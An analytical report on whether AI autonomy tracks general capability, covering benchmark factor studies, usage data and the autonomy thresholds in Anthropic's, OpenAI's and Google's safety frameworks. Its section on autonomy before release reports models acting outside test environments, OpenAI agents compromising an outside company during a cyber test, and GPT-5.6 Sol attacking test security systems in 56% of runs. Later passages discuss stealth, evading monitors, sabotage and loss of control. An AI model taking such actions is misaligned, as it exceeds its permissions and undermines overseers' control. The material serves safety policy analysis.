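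Agents get no human help in these tests, so human involvement is the same for every model. When the time horizon rises from five hours to 40, the agents have mostly become more skilled and persistent, with no more freedom than before. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable measure of autonomous capability, but it doesn't measure permitted or observed autonomy. An ordinary trading program would score close to zero because it can't write software, even though it has been running unattended for years.

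*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) raises a different objection, that time horizons measure only what a system does after someone has told it to act. The scale tests whether a system starts anything by itself. An assessor removes every instruction, schedule and outside event, and watches for activity. Claude Code scored 2.29 out of 5 while working on a task and 0.57 while idle, and all of its idle activity came from schedules that users had set. Presgraves was the only rater, and he had built the highest-scoring system himself, so the comparison between products is weak evidence. Self-started activity is also a poor guide to some risks. A trading program that responds to price changes would do nothing if the assessor removed the prices, but while the market is open it can lose its owner's money without asking anyone.

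### Records of real use

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured observed autonomy directly, using two datasets. The first contained nearly one million individual actions by customers' agents across many kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't link them into sessions. The second contained whole Claude Code sessions, which showed work from start to finish but were overwhelmingly about programming.

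Typical runs in Claude Code stayed short, but the longest runs nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025. They became somewhat shorter again from mid-January. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were probably also trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work.

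Run length is a poor measure of autonomy because a more skilled model's runs can be either shorter or longer. If a new model works twice as fast, a 40-minute job takes 20 minutes, and the agent looks less autonomous even though its user has given it the same freedom. If the model is also good enough for harder jobs, its runs may get longer. Anthropic acknowledges both effects but can't separate them.

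Approval settings are better evidence because they record a choice by the user. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each action and instead watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People who trust the product may also be more likely to keep using it, so these differences could appear even if individual users' habits changed little.

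These figures also date from before auto mode became the default. A high rate of automatic approval would now be weaker evidence of users' trust, because many may never have changed the setting.

Observed autonomy also depends on the model's own behaviour. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. A developer could therefore change observed autonomy by training a model to ask more or fewer questions, without changing its skills or anyone's permissions.

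In the data on single actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest tasks (87%). Claude made these classifications. Anthropic's staff checked a sample and found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

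Anthropic's logs don't show how people use other companies' agents, or whether an employee reviews an agent's work after it leaves Anthropic's systems. Researchers also can't always tell from the logs whether an action was real or a test. Nearly half of the single actions were in software engineering, where results are unusually easy to check, so users may behave differently in medicine or finance. Anthropic's later study covered about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but again only in Claude Code. A trading program that doesn't use a language model would not appear in any of this data. A regulator setting thresholds on observed autonomy would need comparable records from many companies, including some that don't consider themselves AI developers.

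### Reliance on capability benchmarks

Lassiter and Bent, in their September 2026 compendium of ways to evaluate agents, conclude that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. They don't give a count, and their example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, is a set of written descriptions, not a benchmark. The conclusion does fit the time horizon, and it partly fits the assisted evaluation, which sets an agent's level by whether it reaches a pass mark.

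The compendium also lists a more direct measure, the human intervention rate, although it classes this as a safety metric. The rate is either the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in or the number of interventions per step. An agent that takes 400 steps and needs four corrections has a rate of one per 100 steps. A low rate could mean that the agent is skilled or that its supervisor isn't paying attention, so a regulator would also need to know what the agent may do without approval. A trading program that nobody watches would have an intervention rate of zero, which correctly suggests high autonomy, but it would fail almost any general capability benchmark.

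## Whether autonomy and generality rise together

A single threshold on general capability works best if the more general systems are also the more autonomous ones. The ideal test would score many kinds of AI system on both properties, but most of the available evidence is less direct and comes from benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for language models) and surveys of released products. Benchmarks mainly provide evidence about autonomous capability, because they record whether a model can finish a task without help. The surveys cover how much independence products have in use.

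### Finding what scores have in common

Suppose students sit exams in algebra, physics and French. If those who do well in one exam usually do well in the others, a single number for each student would reproduce most of the results. Factor analysis looks for such hidden numbers, called factors, in a table of scores and estimates how much of the variation between students each one explains. Studies of AI treat language models as the students and benchmarks as the exams.

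A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Each sum is called a component. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the first component explains (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K* of the variation. With 12 tests, it explains 8% if the tests are uncorrelated, 54% if *r* is 0.5 and 81% if *r* is 0.79.

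Kearns (2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*) explains that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, including measurement error, whereas factor analysis allows each benchmark some variation of its own. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable. Researchers often decide how many factors to keep by running the same analysis on random numbers and dropping any factor no larger than chance would produce.

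### One dominant factor

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, with no single one dominant, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, then found one strong general factor in a much larger sample. Three analyses from 2026 also found one: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

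| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Burnell and colleagues** | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| **Ilić and Gignac** | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| ***A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*** | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| **Zhu** | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| **Krakauer** | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, the first component usually explains 40–60% of the variation in human intelligence tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variation in benchmark scores to the largest factor, but finds up to three factors larger than chance would produce.

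Some of the agreement between benchmarks reflects release dates. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so scores on two benchmarks can rise together even if they are unrelated among models released at the same time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that this applies to its own finding that pairs of benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.73. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu made a similar adjustment to a statistical model with three factors, the largest factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall.

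Whether to remove the time trend from the correlation between autonomy and generality depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know if the more capable models of 2028 will also be better at working alone can leave the trend in, because it is part of the forecast. To compare two models released in the same month, a regulator needs the correlation with the trend removed.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has started to weaken. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those since. The last figure comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm a change.

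These benchmarks are also weak evidence about autonomy. Krakauer's core set of five covers general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science, and none of them requires a model to carry out a long task on its own. A strong general factor among such tests shows that models good at one kind of question tend to be good at others. Testing whether those models also tend to be better at acting alone requires a set that includes agentic benchmarks, on which models use tools over many steps.

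### Whether agentic tasks stand apart

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks into one number per model. The first component explained about half the variation, with main weights that were all positive and fairly similar. The second had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, such as office work in a simulated company, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls the second component borderline significant and shows its size on a chart without giving a percentage.

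The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. This gives some support to the two-axis view, because a model could be better or worse at agentic work than its general capability would suggest. But the evidence is weak, because the component barely exceeds chance and may partly reflect one company's priorities.

Zhu's 2026 analysis tests this more directly and gives agentic work a larger role. Four of its 12 benchmarks cover paid professional work or agentic tasks, such as jobs on a computer's command line. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and asked whether these four would form a separate factor after adjusting for release date. They did not, and the rule chosen in advance supported only one factor overall, though the four did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three.

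Zhu then hid each of the four agentic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. The other eight benchmarks showed a similar improvement, so it was not specific to agentic benchmarks.

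This is fairly good evidence for the one-axis view, at least for autonomous capability in language models. But it is weaker than it looks from the 77% figure, because the average used to predict one agentic benchmark included the other three. Hiding all four at once would have shown how well ordinary tests predict agentic work, but Zhu didn't do this. Even at 77%, the typical error is nearly half a standard deviation. If agentic scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions would typically miss by about 5, enough to put many borderline models on the wrong side of a threshold.

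Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, although Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

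If the link between autonomy and generality is deep, autonomous capability would keep rising with general capability whatever the rules were. If the link is contingent, a rule that made agentic skill more expensive to build could lead developers to leave it out, which would weaken the correlation that justified a single threshold. Aguirre's proposal to reward developers for leaving out autonomy depends on something like the second case.

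### Differences between kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons for different kinds of work. It also estimated progress in Tesla's driving software with a separate method.

| Domain | Best time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| **Software, mathematics contests and science questions** | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
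| **Using a computer through its screen or a web browser** | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| **Tesla's driving software** | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

If the best model could handle 100-minute software tasks, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter would be 1 to 2.5 minutes. METR used the leading models in each domain rather than one model across all of them, so the ratio describes the gap at the frontier and may differ for any single model.

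Part of the gap may have come from poor tools. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures it examined. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of viewing an image of it. The estimate for OSWorld is uncertain because METR had only overall scores and had to assume that longer tasks became harder for AI at the same rate as in its own software tests.

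The 2025 ratio is probably out of date. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. This doesn't give a new ratio, because the test is different and the 40 minutes is the model's time, not a human's. METR still expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Both sides can cite these results. Horizons in software and computer use were growing at similar rates, with computer use about two years behind, which fits the idea that general progress raises autonomous capability in every domain. But at any one time, the best general models could work unaided for much longer in some domains than in others. A single figure for either a model's autonomy or its general capability would hide these differences.

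Tesla's software is the only narrow system in the comparison. At 0.6 doublings a year, its performance would improve about 3.5-fold in three years, while a horizon that doubles every four months would grow 512-fold. Even so, the software was becoming more reliable without learning to do anything except drive. A narrow system like this can get closer to working alone without becoming more general.

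Even among language models, rankings change with the domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of its index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra initial scores of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software. Astra therefore had the higher overall score but was weaker in software, the field where people use agents most.

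*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model came first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but did badly at software engineering.

### Two indices for current models

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring unaided work than most benchmarks do. It gives agents real freelance projects and reports how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The figures below for the first index come from Epoch AI, and those for the second come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

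| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 174 | 41.3% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 169 | About 21% |

Fable 5.2 scored five points higher than the other model on Epoch AI's general scale, which is only a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But it completed about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard.

Two models can't establish a pattern, though. Any two points lie on a straight line, so if the models differ on both measures, the correlation is always perfect, either positive or negative. Two unrelated indices would put two models in the same order half the time, but they would rank five models identically only 1 time in 120. Adding Claude Opus 5.5 as a third model helps very little because it repeats GPT-6 Astra's result. It shared the top of Epoch AI's index with Astra in October (Mantell and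 Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and also scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

A different pair of models, taken alone, might suggest that general capability and the ability to work unaided are unrelated. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the standards that a human employee would have to meet, although Astra was by then three points ahead on the general index.

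Epoch AI's index includes data from agentic benchmarks, so some correlation with the Remote Labor Index is built in. The Remote Labor Index, like a time horizon, reflects both skill and independence.

There is still much work that agents with high general scores can't do alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks in November. None met the standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on the general index. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement, as Hong and colleagues had also found in October.

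### Products with different levels of autonomy

The AI Agent Index uses Feng and colleagues' scale, which runs from level 1 to level 5, to rate how much independence a product has in use, which benchmarks can't show.

| Type of product | Autonomy level |
|---|---|
| **Chat agents** | 1–3 |
| **Browser agents** | 4–5 |
| **Enterprise agents, during design** | 1–2 |
| **Enterprise agents, once deployed** | 3–5 |

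Chat and browser agents may use different models, so the comparison between them isn't controlled. The enterprise figures are more useful because they cover the same products at two stages. Suppose an employee builds an agent to answer customers' emails, choosing its tools and steps one at a time. Once switched on, the agent replies whenever a message arrives. Its autonomy has risen by at least one level and perhaps four, while the underlying model may be the same.

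The AI Agent Index also reports that autonomy levels are rising as companies release more agents, and 24 of the 30 products came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. Models became more capable over the same period, so autonomy and capability rose together. The ratings are approximate, though. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

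These results weaken the one-axis view much more for permitted autonomy than for autonomous capability, because two products with the same general score could differ by several levels of permitted autonomy.

### Systems missing from the samples

Nearly all of this evidence is about general-purpose language models and products built on them, which can make autonomy and generality look more closely related than they are across AI as a whole. The table below uses invented scores out of 5.

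| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model A** | 2 | 1 |
| **Language model B** | 3 | 2 |
| **Language model C** | 4 | 3 |
| **Language model D** | 5 | 4 |
| **Driverless shuttle** | 1 | 4 |
| **Trading program** | 1 | 5 |

Among the four language models, the correlation between generality and autonomy is 1. Adding the shuttle and the trading program reduces it to −0.14. A study of only the language models would have measured their correlation correctly, but its result would not apply to all six systems.

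Across the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored, which include AlphaGo and Waymo's car, the correlation between autonomy and generality is −0.43. Four systems are too few to establish a negative relationship in general, and the researchers used them to illustrate how much profiles can differ. The result still shows how far the answer depends on which systems a study includes.

The methods exclude narrow systems. Zhu required each model to have scores on at least eight benchmarks. Epoch AI requires four for its general index, so a trading-only program with no benchmark scores would not get an index score. A specialised language model might qualify, but Epoch AI warns that such models may score low despite being very capable in their own domain.

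A narrow sample can also hide a relationship. If researchers compared only the five most capable models of a given month, all five would have nearly the same generality, and small differences in training could obscure any link between generality and autonomy. This may explain part of the fall that Krakauer found among the newest models.

A single threshold can work even if general capability predicts autonomy well only among the most dangerous systems. The benchmark studies support such a threshold reasonably well if all of those systems are general-purpose language models, but they can't show that a driverless car or a trading program is too limited to be that dangerous.

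## What company safety frameworks test

The companies that build the most general models already set thresholds for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets four thresholds. OpenAI has two overlapping documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, and Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three companies list particular abilities or situations and the safeguards that go with them, rather than relying on a single score for general capability.

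A threshold conflates autonomy with generality if a system's autonomy counts toward it only when the system is also general. The table shows what the definitions include. For OpenAI, it covers only the highest level in each category.

| Threshold | Breadth | Independence | Specific harm | Access or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds)** | No | No | Yes | No |
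| **Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings** | No | Moderate | Sabotage | Yes |
| **Anthropic: automated research** | Across AI research | In one of two routes | No | No |
| **OpenAI: biological and chemical weapons** | No | In one of two routes | Yes | No |
| **OpenAI: cyber** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **OpenAI: AI self-improvement** | Across AI research | In one of two routes | No | No |
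| **OpenAI: loss of control** | Most complex projects | Sustained | Evading control | No |
| **Google: weapons, cyber and manipulation** | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Google: stealth and situational awareness** | No | Only evading oversight | Undermining control | No |
| **Google: research acceleration** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Google: research automation** | Across AI research | Yes | No | No |

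### Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomy itself. It covered autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and obtain resources without human help. A model that reached the threshold would have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint because it had decided that these abilities, at the level it first set, did not justify the stronger safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further testing and faster preparation of those safeguards, but would no longer require them automatically.

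Anthropic's version history (2026) describes the autonomy tests of that period as tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Leading models can now finish much longer tasks, so a checkpoint fixed at that length would no longer distinguish between them.

AI research gradually replaced autonomy as the capability being tested. In 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split this into a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up progress. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company rewrote the policy two weeks later, and the current version has no entry-level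 threshold.

Autonomy now appears mainly in the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily and it has both extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model may help train its successors and produce the evidence that they are safe. A model that reaches the threshold in that role could fall well short of it as a customer-service assistant.

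This threshold does not conflate autonomy with generality, because its definition does not require the system to be broad. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it under "autonomy threat model 1". A better criticism is that the policy sets no test for "moderate" autonomy or "extensive" access, so the company has to judge when a system has enough of each.

Anthropic also has a reporting duty that depends on how much autonomy it allows a model. Its regular risk reports must cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if nobody outside the company can use that model.

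The threshold for automated research is harder to classify. Anthropic can reach it by building models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, for example, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would count. Such models would need skill, independence and breadth across AI research, and would miss the threshold if they lacked enough of any one. Like a time horizon, the threshold combines several properties, so a model's failure to reach it doesn't show which one is missing.

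Anthropic can also reach the threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress, if automated research is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold gain (9 × 2).

This route doesn't test autonomy. Models that needed a researcher's approval before every experiment would reach the threshold if they doubled the pace of progress. Fully independent models would not reach it if something else held progress back. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace but automated research kept it at its normal level, Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold under a clarification from July, even though AI had doubled the pace it would otherwise have managed. Anthropic reasons that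 the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, whereas a steady overall pace may simply continue. It concedes that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had crossed this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

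A threshold based on a company's pace of AI development can give earlier warning than a test of one model, but it will be much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic may eventually treat pace separately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is planning a framework on how fast AI development should proceed, alongside safeguards for individual models.

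The charge of conflation is partly fair for the automated research threshold, but Anthropic combines autonomy and generality there deliberately, because it is worried about AI systems taking over the whole research process, which would require both. The policy's lack of a threshold for hacking is a more serious gap. An Anthropic model could learn to break into well-defended systems by itself without reaching any of the four thresholds, unless it was also in a position to commit sabotage or accelerate research.

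### OpenAI

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) included "model autonomy" among its tracked categories. In April 2025, OpenAI split this category into three. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies but doesn't use as formal triggers.

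OpenAI tracks a category only if there is a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the ability that would cause it. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause with earlier tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Long-range autonomy did not qualify because OpenAI did not think it understood well enough how the ability would lead to harm. This is a reasonable objection to a threshold on autonomy alone, since the damage depends on what a system does while nobody is directing it.

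OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy covers the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, but only if those actions are enough to cause a serious harm such as a cyberattack. A simple trading program that runs undirected for months would not qualify.

The change weakened the link between autonomy and safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. If a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would, the framework requires better security but doesn't automatically require safeguards against misalignment. Yet a model used that widely in research would have unusually good opportunities to tamper with its successors.

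OpenAI considers autonomy again when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Staff can argue that a misaligned model is safe because it can't carry out the harm alone, or because restricted permissions prevent it from acting. These arguments correspond closely to autonomous capability and permitted autonomy, so OpenAI has reason to assess both. However, it uses the results more to justify deploying a model than to trigger extra caution.

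The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet new legal requirements, has tiers for both cyberattacks and loss of control. A model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches that tier if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. To reach the top loss-of-control tier, a model must outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, work autonomously for long periods, and be stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect its attempts to evade control.

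The invented systems below show how differently the two tiers work.

| System | Top cyber tier? | Top loss-of-control tier? |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking agent that breaks into many protected systems alone but can do nothing else** | Yes | No, too narrow |
| **Chat model that outperforms experts on most projects but needs direction at every step** | No | No, not autonomous enough |
| **Agent that outperforms experts and works alone for weeks, but can't hide from monitors** | Depends on its hacking skill | No, not stealthy enough |
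| **The same agent, able to hide from monitors** | Depends on its hacking skill | Yes |

OpenAI's framework therefore conflates autonomy with generality in its loss-of-control tier but not in its cyber tier. A hacking agent that could escape its developer's network and hide elsewhere would be hard to shut down, even if it had no unrelated skills such as legal writing. That agent would still fall under the cyber tier if the framework covered it, but the framework applies only to models that the relevant laws define as frontier or systemic-risk models, which may exclude a small specialist system. OpenAI also describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for risks from self-improvement, so it may later separate the conditions.

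### GPT-6 Astra and the cyber threshold

The Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The Critical level for cyber is worded almost identically to the top cyber tier of the Governance Framework.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

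OpenAI reported three main pieces of evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in browser software, and Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

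This evidence shows skill more clearly than independence. OpenAI paraphrases the threshold as working "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention", and doesn't report how often the experts stepped in. The examples also involve only one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to many critical systems. Still, choosing the stricter label made sense, because wrongly rating Astra as High would have removed the requirement for safeguards during development.

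Because of the label, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and later limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Wider access for defenders was to follow.

Astra's designation shows that OpenAI could apply the threshold without first deciding how broad the model was. Because Astra is a general model, the designation doesn't show that the company would catch a narrow hacking agent. Astra probably falls short of the top loss-of-control tier, since in Epoch AI's tests it did not meet the standards for an ordinary employee, let alone outperform leading experts.

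### Autonomy before release

An autonomous model can cause harm before it has any users. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised an outside company's systems during a cyber test. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that other models had also acted outside their test environments.

Astra was not involved in the OpenAI incident, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to check whether models would attack the security systems around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra never did. Astra would therefore rank as more dangerous under a threshold on autonomous capability, but Sol would rank as more dangerous on a measure of unauthorised actions. OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect security restrictions,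 so Astra's result may not hold in situations unlike the test.

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of training and testing, which previously missed some training runs in which models could use tools. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools. It monitors every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks.

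These rules combine a capability level with access to tools, so the same model may need monitoring in one setting but not in another. OpenAI has promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments models operate in. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. If the revised framework follows this pattern, the autonomy a model is allowed could become one trigger for a safeguard.

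### Google DeepMind

In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) treated autonomy as a separate domain, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) reorganised the framework around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's.

The current version of Google's framework sets "critical" levels for severe harm and lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. To define a critical level, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need. The cyber level, for example, covers models that help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model can reach this level by guiding a human attacker through each step or by doing most of the work itself. Google evaluates agency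 and tool use when assessing a risk, but gives neither its own threshold.

The closest replacement for the old autonomy domain is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it can understand its own circumstances and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This is narrower than autonomy. For example, a trading program acts without approval but doesn't try to conceal its actions. A model that works only briefly at a time might still do so.

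Once a model reaches this level, Google assesses "high-risk internal deployments", such as using the model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. It can add monitoring or limit what the model may do. Permitted autonomy therefore affects the safeguards but not whether the model reaches the threshold.

Google's individual levels mostly keep autonomy and generality separate because they depend on specific harms. But the framework applies only to frontier models, which its glossary defines as displaying "significant generality" and performing a wide range of tasks. Every level therefore requires generality, and a narrow system is excluded no matter how independently it acts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is less restrictive. It can cover any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including one that OpenAI uses only internally, and it doesn't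 explicitly require the system to be general.

Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, has thresholds for both the automation of AI research and its speed.

| Company | Automation | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the expected rate and the fastest earlier rate |
| **OpenAI (Critical)** | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
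| **Google** | Models could do the work of any team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

If models could replace every researcher at four times the cost, they would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. If the rate of progress tripled from the same baseline, it would cross Anthropic's threshold for speed but not OpenAI's. Google gives no figure for speed, and its phrase "any team" is ambiguous. It probably means that models could replace whichever team Google chose, which would require broad ability across AI research. If replacing a single team is enough, a much narrower system could qualify.

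Google's speed threshold also requires that someone has used the model to accelerate AI development. An equally capable model that Google's researchers could not use would not reach the threshold. Google expects any acceleration to come from models built into a research process, so it makes sense to measure the results of that process. But a model can reach such a threshold only after progress has sped up, so the warning comes late.

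### Who has to follow the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most of the policies describe capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. All 12 explain how the company will hold itself accountable and update its policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Seven cover elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities during testing. Elicitation is especially important for autonomy, because a model tested without good tools and scaffolding may look unable to work alone.

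Each framework binds only the company that wrote it. A trading firm that builds its own agent has no duties under any of them, and neither does an AI developer that publishes no policy. Some laws now require developers to have frameworks, but the companies still choose most of the thresholds.

The commitments also depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without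 comparable protection. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google considers what other public models can already do when deciding whether the risk from its own is acceptable.

Companies can also move a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. After the February rewrite, two of them revised the definition of automated research. Anthropic described the April revision mainly as a clarification. It publishes a record of every change, and its board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy doesn't require any regulator to agree.

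## What laws test

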